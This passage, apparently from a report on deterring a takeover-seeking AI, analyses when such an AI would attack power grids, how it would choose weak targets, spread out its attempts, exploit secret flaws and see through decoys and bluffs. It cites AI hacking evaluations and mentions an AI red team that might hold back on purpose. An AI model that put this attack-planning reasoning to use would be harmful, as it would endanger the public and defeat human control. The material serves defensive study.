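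An AI that cares only about taking over makes the same comparison but prefers the opposite result. If a well-informed AI passes up a decent chance, it probably expects to gain more from the delay than people will. People are better placed if the AI has underestimated how quickly they will improve their defences, or if it has a peaceful alternative it likes.

Ord warns that AI may speed up programming and capabilities research more than it speeds up work on alignment or government policy. People would then be less prepared for any given level of AI capability than they otherwise would be, and each month of waiting would strengthen the AI more than it strengthened the defenders. Slowing AI development could reverse this by giving people longer to prepare. But *A “weak” AGI* points out that slower training runs also give an existing AI more time to plan and carry out a takeover before a competitor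 appears.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models a race between a cooperative pool of AI systems and an uncooperative one. Each pool grows at its own rate, and work in the cooperative pool sometimes accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Developers detect a fraction of the misbehaviour and correct that fraction at a certain speed. The outcome is good only if the uncooperative share of systems stays low permanently.

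A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the share of systems that developers can monitor may decide whom delay helps. Suppose the uncooperative pool would grow by 10 per cent a month if nobody intervened, and that each month developers can correct 30 per cent of the systems they monitor. If they can monitor half of the pool, they remove 15 per cent of it and it shrinks by 5 per cent a month, so delay helps the developers. If they can monitor only a quarter, they remove 7.5 per cent and the pool grows by 2.5 per cent a month, even before any new accidents add to it. An AI that waits a year would then have about a third more allies.

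## Can defenders lower the AI's best chance and raise its costs?

Delay, wages and warnings all help people more if an attack is unlikely to succeed. But an AI that can choose its target will attack wherever it expects to do best, so deterrence depends on its chance of success with its best option, not on its average chance.

Suppose the AI's break-even chance is 5 per cent and it can attack any of ten utilities. Nine have isolated their control networks, so the AI has a 1 per cent chance of success against each. The tenth still lets engineers log in from home with a password, which gives the AI a 20 per cent chance. The average is 2.9 per cent, well below break-even, but the AI attacks the tenth utility. It would still do so if the other nine spent heavily to cut their figure to 0.1 per cent, but it would attack none of the ten if the tenth alone cut its figure to 4 per cent.

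The nine might therefore gain more by helping to pay for the tenth's defences than by improving their own, if a blackout there could spread to them. The tenth has little reason to act alone, because it would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. This is an argument for minimum security standards or public money.

The AI may prefer an attack that is less likely to succeed if success would be worth more. An attack on a rural substation might have a 20 per cent chance of a result worth 10 to the AI, and an attack on a national control centre a 4 per cent chance of a result worth 100. If the AI loses nothing by failing, the expected values are 2 and 4, so it prefers the control centre, even though it is better defended.

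Several layers of defence lower the AI's chance of success only on the route they cover. In the earlier five-step example, they left the AI an 8 per cent chance. If another route has only two steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, the AI can avoid the five layers by taking that route and have a 36 per cent chance.

A long list of targets can also defeat deterrence because the AI may misjudge some of them. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of success against each of 100 utilities, but its estimates are rough, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it wrongly rates each one above 5 per cent. There is then an 87 per cent chance that at least one target looks worth attacking. The attack will probably fail, but the defences will not have dissuaded the AI from trying.

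### A hundred cheap attempts

An attacker can make up for a low chance of success by trying often. If an AI makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the whole campaign has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, far above the break-even chance of 5 per cent.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If one utility's relays reject the AI's commands, the same relays elsewhere will probably reject them too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the relays have a flaw the AI can exploit. If they do, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and if they do not, every attempt fails. A single attempt has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about 10 per cent, much lower than if the attempts were independent. However, when every utility uses the same equipment, an AI that finds a flaw can exploit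 it everywhere.

Failed attempts also alert defenders. The next table assumes that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, that attempts are otherwise independent, and that the AI must stop as soon as a failure exposes it.

| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI | Chance that a campaign of up to 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
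| 50% | 2.0% |

Defenders who notice one failure in five can therefore dissuade this AI without strengthening the barriers. This assumes that exposure ends the campaign, which favours the defenders. Engineers who spot an intrusion may not be able to find the AI on its rented servers, and it could start again with another method. But if the AI has found one rare flaw that would open 50 control networks, and defenders notice it failing at the first, it may lose its chance at the other 49. Good logs, shared quickly, make each failure more damaging to the AI.

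Criminals who use AI already rely on repeating attacks at low cost. The journalist Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen these attacks increase markedly since September. The agency found that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Organisations that neglected basic precautions now had less room for error.

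### What hijackers and embassy attackers did instead

The best evidence on how attackers respond to stronger defences comes from aircraft hijacking. In January 1973 the American government began requiring airlines to screen all passengers, usually with metal detectors, and to search their hand luggage. Hijackings in the United States fell from around thirty in 1972 to one or two in 1973.

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976*, the economist William Landes (1978) used regression analysis to separate the effects of screening from those of arrest and imprisonment. He estimated that without screening, and with the chance of arrest still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976. Screening cost $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking it prevented.

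Denial accounts for only part of that reduction. Landes found that a higher risk of arrest and longer sentences also discouraged hijackers, and a detector at the gate raises the risk of arrest as well as reducing the chance of success. Many hijackers had wanted to reach Cuba, and in February 1973 the Cuban and American governments agreed to return or prosecute them.

Landes counted only hijackings. Fifteen years later, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether a policy against one kind of attack led to more of another. They analysed quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist incident together, covering 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassies fell but assassinations of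 officials elsewhere rose.

This is displacement, in which an attacker moves from a hardened target to another target or method. The 1998 embassy bombers moved from one region to another, but Enders and Sandler found that attackers also change their methods. They found no lasting benefit from the main act of punishment they studied, the American air raid on Libya in 1986. Attacks rose briefly after the raid.

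Displacement can cancel the benefit of hardening even if the number of attacks falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that metal detectors prevent ten hijackings and lead to four extra kidnappings. There are six fewer attacks, but total harm rises if each kidnapping does three times as much harm as a hijacking. Defenders should consider an attacker's second-best option before closing off the best one.

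In some ways, an AI could probably switch attacks more easily than a terrorist group. A hijacker who turns to kidnapping needs a hiding place, local helpers and different skills, whereas an AI that can write malicious software for attacking a power company can probably write a version for a water company within hours. But an AI that exists only on servers cannot kidnap anyone unless it recruits people or controls machines, so blocking its computer-based routes may leave it with options it is much worse at.

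Human security testers have shown how much a single weak route matters inside one organisation. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) described a test attack on a federal civilian organisation. Its team took over one part of the network but lacked the credentials to move from there into the Windows part. In a parallel effort, the team got into the Windows part by phishing (tricking staff with fraudulent messages) and then found unprotected administrator passwords. It took control of the whole Windows domain and crossed into an outside partner's network. Nobody at the organisation noticed during the first phase of the test.

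### More warheads on each missile

Denial may also lead attackers to develop new methods. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both worked on defences against ballistic missiles. Both also built decoys, manoeuvrable warheads, and missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

Putting several warheads on each missile favoured the attacker. A hundred interceptors that each destroy one warhead could stop a hundred missiles with one warhead each. If each missile carries ten warheads, 900 get through. The defender then needs 900 more interceptors to stop them all, while the attacker has built no extra missiles. In 1985 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze proposed that a missile defence should be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it must cost less than overcoming the addition.

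Missile defence was only part of the reason for multiple warheads, which were also a cheap way to threaten more targets. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that strictly limited missile defences, yet both kept adding warheads for years. So the episode supports the claim that attackers can outpace a defence, but it is weaker evidence that the defence caused them to use a wider range of methods.

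Hardening probably has even less influence on how broad an AI's abilities are, because developers already train their models, for commercial reasons, to be good at almost everything. It could matter more for an attacker that starts with a narrow speciality, such as a group that builds one type of drone, but a general-purpose AI may already have the equivalent of many warheads. Under Nitze's test, which is still useful here, a new rule in the relays is worthwhile as a deterrent if it costs defenders less than it costs the AI to get round it. AI systems have recently become able to get round obstacles very cheaply, which makes that test harder to pass.

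### How hard computer targets are now

The British government's AI Security Institute measures this by having models try to break into simulated company networks without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the Institute published in April 2026, described the first full takeover of The Last Ones, a weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over. The Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

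It failed on Cooling Tower, a network with industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the office part and never really tested the industrial part. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of the same model later succeeded on both.

The Institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak route for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

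| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 75 per cent. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. A hundred attempts with the newer model would cost $16,800. Computing costs will not deter an AI that can earn or steal even modest sums.

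Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details three conditions that favoured the attacker. The Institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute had intended, similar to that of an intruder with a foothold but no login details. Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

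The missing safeguards matter less for a rogue AI than for a criminal who uses the public version of a model, because an escaped copy would run without its developer's filters and would have no reason to refuse its own plans. The extra access matters a lot for an AI attacking from outside, but an AI that already works inside a company would start with access of its own.

The lack of active defenders is the biggest reason not to apply the results directly to a well-run utility. Speed could erode even that protection, however. Suppose a security team has a steady chance of noticing an intruder and takes ten hours on average. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would then go unnoticed 1.4 per cent of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 21 per cent of the time. The team is just as good in both cases. If the AI's break-even chance is 5 per cent, the same team deters the slower model and not the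 faster one. (The calculation assumes that an attack succeeds if nobody notices it, and that a careful intruder is as easy to spot as a careless one.)

Tests built on real systems show that many targets still withstand attack by AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 such challenges (38 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The 140 that Astra failed are good news for whoever runs those systems, but they do less to deter an AI that can find out which targets are weak and attack those instead.

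Defenders have the same tools. In November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, pointed out that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But the last few flaws matter most. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an AI has a 20 per cent chance of finding each one that remains. If the program's makers fix 95, the AI still has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other five. If they fix 99, its chance falls to 20 per cent.

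A fix also protects the utility only once it is installed. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that most of the models that reached real systems during tests that summer did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Removing these easy routes is therefore still worthwhile, even though the best models can find harder ones.

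### Flaws that only the attacker knows

Defenders can harden systems only against weaknesses they know about or can guess. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies told the American government and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

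Two days earlier, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had confirmed that a new discovery was valid and affected algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Organisations that relied on those algorithms had been less secure than they thought, through no fault of their own.

In this case defenders found out early, because the companies were looking for such weaknesses and reported them. A rogue AI with the same ability would have no reason to report anything. Suppose a utility's relays accept only commands with a valid digital signature, and an AI has privately worked out how to forge one. Even if the utility publishes its design and passes every inspection it invites, the AI will still attack.

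Average odds are misleading when the AI knows something the defender doesn't. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that the AI knows of a secret flaw that would let it succeed 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, its chance of success is 1 per cent. The utility's overall estimate is then about 3.7 per cent, below the break-even chance of 5 per cent, so the utility may expect no attack. But an AI that knows of the flaw will attack and probably win. The defences will dissuade only an AI that they would almost certainly have stopped anyway.

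Defenders can reduce this risk by using protections that do not share the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI note that the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are not affected by the findings. If the relays required two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, and the AI had a 3 per cent chance of knowing a flaw in each, it would know both flaws in about one case in 1,100. That assumes the two chances are independent, which is doubtful for an AI that is exceptionally good at mathematics.

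Switching to the newer standards also takes time. Both companies had planned to switch several years from now, and have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. An AI that learned of the weaknesses today would have months to exploit them, and longer against organisations with less money and expertise.

### Strategies that no human could foresee

Security experts at least look for undiscovered flaws. Carlsmith worries more about superhuman strategies, which he defines as those that humans either could not have come up with in advance or could not recognise as dangerous even while the AI was carrying them out. Nobody would think to block the first kind, and monitoring would not help against the second.

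Defenders can lose to an AI that has no superhuman strategies if it has too many ordinary ones for them to block. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to guard it. The guard could have thought of any one of the thief's plans but cannot block them all in advance, and most look innocent until it is too late. If the thief has 100 possible plans and the guard has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one stays open.

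Zero Energy is a mild example of the problem. Security professionals had designed and reviewed it, but the models still found attack routes that nobody had deliberately included. The Institute observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier tests. People had missed these strategies, but the experts could understand them afterwards.

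Defenders usually hire their own attackers, known as a red team, and fix whatever weaknesses they find. To test defences against a superhuman AI, the red team would have to be superhuman too. Carlsmith suggests that developers can reduce the risk of the red team itself escaping by having it try one step at a time. If an escape would take five steps, the red team attempts each separately, so succeeding at any one of them doesn't let it out.

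A red team's failure to find an attack is more reassuring the better the red team is. Suppose defenders think there is an even chance that a workable attack exists. If the red team would find it 70 per cent of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 23 per cent. If the red team would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 per cent. An AI acting as the red team might also hold back on purpose, leaving the flaw for later. Even an honest AI as capable as the attacker may not think of the same plan.

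Carlsmith thinks defenders have one advantage, since recognising an attack in progress is easier than listing every possible attack beforehand. That favours monitoring over fixed barriers, at least against an AI whose plans the monitors can understand.

### Barriers that do not run on software

Some defences are less vulnerable to undiscovered flaws because they are simple enough to understand completely. A disconnected cable cannot carry any command, however sophisticated. A one-way data link sends readings out of a control room through a transmitter on the inside and a receiver on the outside, with no hardware to carry a signal back. By contrast, a modern relay that checks commands is a small computer and may have flaws of its own.

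A physical barrier can prevent harm from software errors that its designers don't know about. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced some of them to software errors. The earlier Therac-20 contained one of the same errors, but it also had separate hardware that physically prevented an unsafe dose, so the error blew fuses and injured nobody. However, no attacker was looking for a way around the hardware, so the case is better evidence about unknown flaws than about deliberate attacks.

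A real attack much like the one on the grid took place in Ukraine in December 2015. Intruders remotely opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off some 225,000 customers, and damaged the equipment that let control centres operate the breakers from a distance. Crews drove out, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Manual control let the defenders recover without needing to know how the intruders had got in.

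Quick recovery made the attack less valuable but does not seem to have deterred the attackers. A year later, intruders blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour with new software that could operate the breakers automatically. Manual controls again limited the harm, but an hour might be enough for an AI that needed only a short period of confusion.

In biology, filters and ultraviolet light also work when defenders don't know exactly which microbe they face. A vaccine usually has to match a particular microbe, which an attacker may be able to alter. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of a very wide range of microbes, although some resist it better than others. Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009), in *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission*, tested it in a Lima hospital by piping air from a ward with tuberculosis patients to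 guinea pigs. The share of exposed animals that became infected was 35 per cent with the ward's ultraviolet lights off and 9.5 per cent with them on.

That reduction could turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one if most infections happened in rooms with such lights. But an attacker could still choose a microbe that spreads through food or water, or release one outdoors. The trial also measured protection against a natural disease, so it offers no direct evidence that such defences would deter an attacker.

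Physical barriers have a weakness that software does not, because people have to operate and maintain them. If an AI cannot send a command to an isolated substation, it can try to bribe or deceive a technician into connecting a laptop. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance with each of 20 technicians. If any one of them can let it in, its chance of success is 88 per cent. If the utility assigns the technicians to ten fixed pairs and both members have to agree, that chance falls to just under 10 per cent even if nobody reports the approach, and a single report could end the campaign.

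## Can defences be shown without helping the attacker?

An AI decides whether to attack based on its estimated chance of success, which may be higher or lower than its real chance. The table shows what follows for an AI with a break-even chance of 5 per cent, when its real chance is 1 per cent against a strongly defended utility and 30 per cent against a weakly defended one.

| Utility | Chance the AI believes it has | What the AI does | Result |
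|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | Leaves it alone | No attack |
| Strong | 30% | Attacks | The attack fails 99 times in 100 |
| Weak | 30% | Attacks | The attack succeeds three times in ten |
| Weak | 1% | Leaves it alone | No attack while the mistake lasts |

In the second row, the AI is overconfident, as Aum Shinrikyo was about biological weapons. The defence stops the attack but did not deter it. Better relays would hardly help this utility, which instead needs the AI to know about the relays already installed.

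The weak utility in the last row benefits from a bluff, which may be unintentional. It may have announced relays that it never installed, or the AI may have assumed that every utility has them. The utility loses this protection if the AI finds an invoice showing that the order was never completed.

An AI's beliefs may also be out of date. A language model learns much of what it knows from text written before its training ended, so it may believe a utility is poorly defended even though the utility isolated its control network last month. An AI with internet access can check, but only if the utility has published something about the change.

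### Why proof of a defence can weaken it

A government that threatens retaliation has to convince its enemy that it is willing to act. It can do so by paying for something expensive that a bluffing government probably wouldn't, such as stationing troops in an ally's territory. Economists call this a costly signal. It works less well for denial, where the question is whether the defence works. A utility could spend $50 million on either good or faulty relays, so the spending shows that it takes security seriously but is weak evidence of the AI's chance of success. As with the BioWatch sensors, years of spending may not produce a defence that works.

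To show that its relays work, the utility could explain which commands they reject, who can override them and what happens when one breaks down. With these details, the AI could better estimate its chance of success, but it would also know where to look for a weakness.

Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how many AIs it dissuades and how much it helps the others. Suppose that every AI attacks if the defence is secret, and that a share *d* of them would give up if they knew about it. Let *q*ₕ be an attacker's chance of success against the hidden defence and *q*ₛ its chance once the details are public. Disclosure then reduces the number of successful attacks only if

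$$d > 1 - \frac{q_h}{q_s}$$

If publishing details of a defence raises an attack's chance of success from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, publication must dissuade more than two-thirds of would-be attackers to reduce the expected number of successful attacks. If it raises the chance only to 1.2 per cent, dissuading a little over one in six is enough. Failed attacks also do some damage, which strengthens the case for publication. But the AIs that still attack will include those with nothing to lose, and publication will have made them better informed.

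Publicising a defence can also suggest an attack. A utility that describes how it guards against false readings from its temperature sensors may give someone the idea of faking the readings. A very capable AI would probably have thought of this already, but a weaker one or a human criminal might not have.

### Publishing the result without the method

A utility could hire experts to attack its network, then announce how often they failed without saying what they tried. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten failures in a row would happen 60 per cent of the time, so they would prove little. Fifty-nine failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so they would be fairly good evidence that the experts' chance of success on each attempt was below 5 per cent.

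However, the result is evidence about the experts' chance of success, so an AI that thinks it is more skilled than they are will discount it. The AI may also suspect that the utility invented the exercise, since a poorly defended utility could make the same announcement.

An outside inspector makes such a claim harder to fake. Suppose half of all utilities are strong, and the inspector certifies 95 per cent of the strong ones and mistakenly certifies 20 per cent of the weak ones. An AI that knows this will estimate its chance of success against a certified utility at about 6 per cent, and will attack. If the inspector mistakenly certifies only 10 per cent of the weak utilities, the AI's estimate falls to about 3.8 per cent, and it leaves certified utilities alone. But its estimate for an uncertified utility is then about 28 per cent, so it can use the list of certificates to choose targets.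 Inspectors can reduce this problem by giving weak utilities time to make repairs before publishing anything.

A standing prize for anyone who breaks in is a credible signal of strong defences, because it is expensive only for a utility with weak ones. A utility offering $1 million can expect to pay $10,000 a year if outsiders have a 1 per cent annual chance of winning, but $500,000 if they have a 50 per cent chance. An unclaimed prize is still weak evidence that the defences would stop an attacker that wants control of the grid more than it wants $1 million.

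The best solution is a defence that works even if the attacker knows its whole design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even after the enemy captures the system. Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can read the design of AES, the American government's standard cipher, and only the key is secret. An attacker who tried a trillion 128-bit keys a second would need more than a billion billion years to try half of them. An AI can do this calculation itself, so it does not have to trust the defender.

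The calculation assumes that there is no mathematical shortcut. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show that long public scrutiny can miss one. Few defences are as easy to analyse as a cipher, but some physical barriers come close. A utility can publish the full design of a one-way data link, and an AI that studies it still cannot send a command back through the link.

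### Trackers that thieves could and could not identify

Two studies of car theft compare hidden and announced protection using the same device, Lojack. Installers hide this radio transmitter, which is about the size of a deck of cards, in one of many possible places in a car. It stays silent until the owner reports a theft, when the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal.

Car owners in American cities could buy a tracker called Lojack, but the cars had no stickers, so thieves could not tell which ones had it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. They used data from 57 large cities between 1981 and 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture notes on their work. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack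 Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), gives their estimate that every three trackers installed in central cities prevented one theft a year.

This effect is large given that only about 2 per cent of cars had a tracker five years after Lojack entered a city. According to the lecture notes, so few trackers could matter because gangs steal many cars. If 3 per cent of cars have trackers, a gang that steals 50 cars a year has a 78 per cent chance of taking at least one of them, and a gang that steals 100 has a 95 per cent chance. One car with a tracker could lead the police to the whole business, and in Los Angeles Lojack helped them break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars. The police also made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had a tracker, so fear of punishment probably explains part of the effect.

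In Mexico, by contrast, Ford installed the same device in all new cars of certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare the risk of theft before and after the programme began. The protected cars became 48 per cent less likely to be stolen, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thieves took about 22 more cars a year in states without the programme, mainly the same Ford models. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states, so the size of this displacement is uncertain.

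Both schemes publicised the trackers but kept some details secret. American thieves could learn that trackers were in use but not which cars had them, while Mexican thieves knew which models had them but not where in the car they were. According to the draft, the company avoided stickers because advertising a tracker might prompt thieves to take steps against it.

An AI that reads everything published would respond to the Mexican scheme much as the thieves did, by avoiding the protected models. Under the American scheme it would learn only the share of cars with trackers, which is what defenders would want it to know. Suppose one in ten of a region's several hundred substations has a hidden alarm that would stop the whole attack, and the AI must open the breakers at 30 of them. Its chance of avoiding every alarm is about 4 per cent. If the utility publishes a list of the alarms, the AI can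 choose 30 substations that have none. Hidden alarms would deter an AI much less if it needed only one substation, because it would have a 90 per cent chance of choosing one without an alarm.

The utility would also have to hide the list from an AI that can break into a supplier's order book, which is harder than hiding it from a car thief. Utilities may not want hidden alarms anyway. NBER reports that Lojack owners and their insurers received less than 10 per cent of its total benefit, because car theft fell for everyone. Unlike a visible alarm, a hidden one also protects the neighbours of the utility that pays for it, so utilities deciding alone will probably buy too few hidden alarms.

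### Warnings to intruders who are already inside

Announcing a penalty did much less than announcing trackers. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to attack. Once an intruder had broken in, some computers displayed a banner threatening legal sanctions and the others displayed no banner. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

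The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with fast connections, which are more useful to an intruder. Roberts (2014), *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*, reports that many of these intruders were people typing at a keyboard, not automated programs.

Later experiments were not much more encouraging. Testa and colleagues (2017) found in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* that a banner discouraged intruders with ordinary access from exploring the system or changing files, but had no such effect on those with administrator access. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime prevention programmes, rates the banners as ineffective and notes that their overall effect on this behaviour was not statistically significant.

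These experiments tested a threat of punishment, since the banner did nothing to stop an intruder who ignored it. It also appeared only after the break-in, so it could not have prevented a first attempt. An AI that reads everything published would know that the text is standard, that displaying it takes almost no effort and that researchers have found little effect, so it would have no reason to change its estimate of its chances of success. By contrast, a notice that a utility has isolated its breakers from the internet describes an obstacle that the AI would have to overcome.

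### Decoys that attackers know about

The most direct comparison of hidden and announced defences used decoys, which are fake computers that waste an intruder's time and raise an alarm when touched. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed data on 123 professional security testers, who each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network. Every copy had 50 real computers, and about half also had 50 decoys. Some testers in both groups read beforehand that "There may be deception on the network."

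One measure of their progress was how often they tried to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw, against the real computers. The table gives the average number of alerts these attempts would have triggered in standard detection software.

| | Not told about deception | Told about deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| Decoys | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Decoys combined with a warning about them held the testers back most. The warning had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys, although some testers who received it blamed their failures on traps that did not exist. One tester who had been warned about real decoys identified a few, but also mistook real computers for honeypots (decoys): "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

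The warning did not keep testers away. Warned testers reached their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others, apparently because they went looking for the deception. This is therefore better evidence that announced decoys hinder an attack than that they prevent one. The testers were also being paid and had nothing to lose, and no security team was there to respond.

The warning was vague, so it revealed very little. In an earlier case study, attackers learned much more. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes how a three-person team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team did not know about the decoys and aimed 83 per cent of its attacks at them, though they made up only 19 per cent of the machines. The second time, the team knew about the decoys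 but still could not pick them out. The third time, the researchers removed the decoys and said they were still there. The team confidently labelled some real machines as fakes and never discovered that the decoys were gone.

Before the fourth attack, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide. This full disclosure let the team learn what set off the alarms and avoid them, but only by using slower and older methods. The results are suggestive at best, because there was only one team and it gained experience with each attack.

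AI attackers may be harder to fool. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that Rouxii, an AI system for testing network security, correctly identified common open-source decoys in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions included known clues, and in 19 per cent without them. Anyone can study an open-source decoy, and an AI could collect the clues itself from published material. *Rouxii* (2026), the paper on the system, cautions that results from human attackers may not apply to AI ones. *Optional Traps* (2026) adds that few studies compare a network containing decoys with an equally hardened one without them, so it remains unclear how much deception contributes.

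### Bluffing an accurate observer

Carlsmith thinks a capable AI's accuracy makes it easier to convince of the truth. That accuracy also helps it see through a bluff. The bluff in the case study worked on three people who had one day to look around. An AI could check a utility's announcement against the utility's accounts, its suppliers' records, its job advertisements and the software its computers appear to run.

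Bluffs harm honest defenders too. Suppose 100 utilities announce that they have installed one-way links, but some are lying. An AI's attack has a 1 per cent chance of success against an honest utility and a 30 per cent chance against a liar. If the AI cannot tell them apart and 10 per cent are lying, its average chance is 3.9 per cent and it attacks none of them. If 20 per cent are lying, its average chance is 6.8 per cent and any of them is worth attacking. An AI that could identify the liars would attack only those, so honest utilities are safer, and bluffers less safe, when the attacker can see defences accurately.

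An AI may doubt even accurate claims because it has good reasons to distrust their source. Since people have already made fake offers to AIs, Carlsmith suggests setting up a communication channel that nobody ever uses to deceive them. Defenders could do something similar. For instance, they could have a regulator publish only test results it has checked and forbid it to bluff, even when a bluff might prevent an attack. They would give up some short-term protection in return for being believed later.

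### When a weak target looks like a trap

An AI may also leave a weak target alone because it suspects a trap or a test. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an AI attacker, unlike a fixed script, can use signs of deception to decide whether a machine is still worth attacking. Suppose a utility appears to have left its control network open, and an attack would have a 60 per cent chance of success if the opening is real and none if it is a trap. An AI with a break-even chance of 20 per cent will hold back if it thinks a trap is more than two-thirds likely. With a break-even chance of 5 per cent, it will attack unless it is about 92 per cent sure the opening is a trap.

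In these figures, a trap counts as an ordinary failure. A trap may be worse for the AI, because whoever set it is watching and will learn that the AI is rogue. If the extra loss from exposure is half as large as the gain from success, the AI with the 5 per cent break-even chance will hold back once it thinks a trap is more than 50 per cent likely. An AI that would lose nothing by exposure has no reason to be more cautious about traps than about any other failure.

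Suspicion can therefore protect some targets that have no real defences, including ones whose owners never set a trap. Defenders could encourage this suspicion by making real computers look like decoys as well as decoys look real. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) tested the idea on human attackers, but with too few participants to show whether it works. Against an AI it would be another bluff, and would fail once the AI could reliably tell the two apart.

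Suspicion can also weaken honest signals. An AI that thinks its situation may be staged has reason to doubt the inspector's certificate, the published test results and the open control network. It then has to rely on its earlier beliefs, which may overestimate or underestimate the defences. If it concludes that the power grid is simulated, it may see nothing to gain from an attack, or it may see no harm in trying and attack a real utility with excellent defences.

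## Do AI systems weigh their chances before they act?

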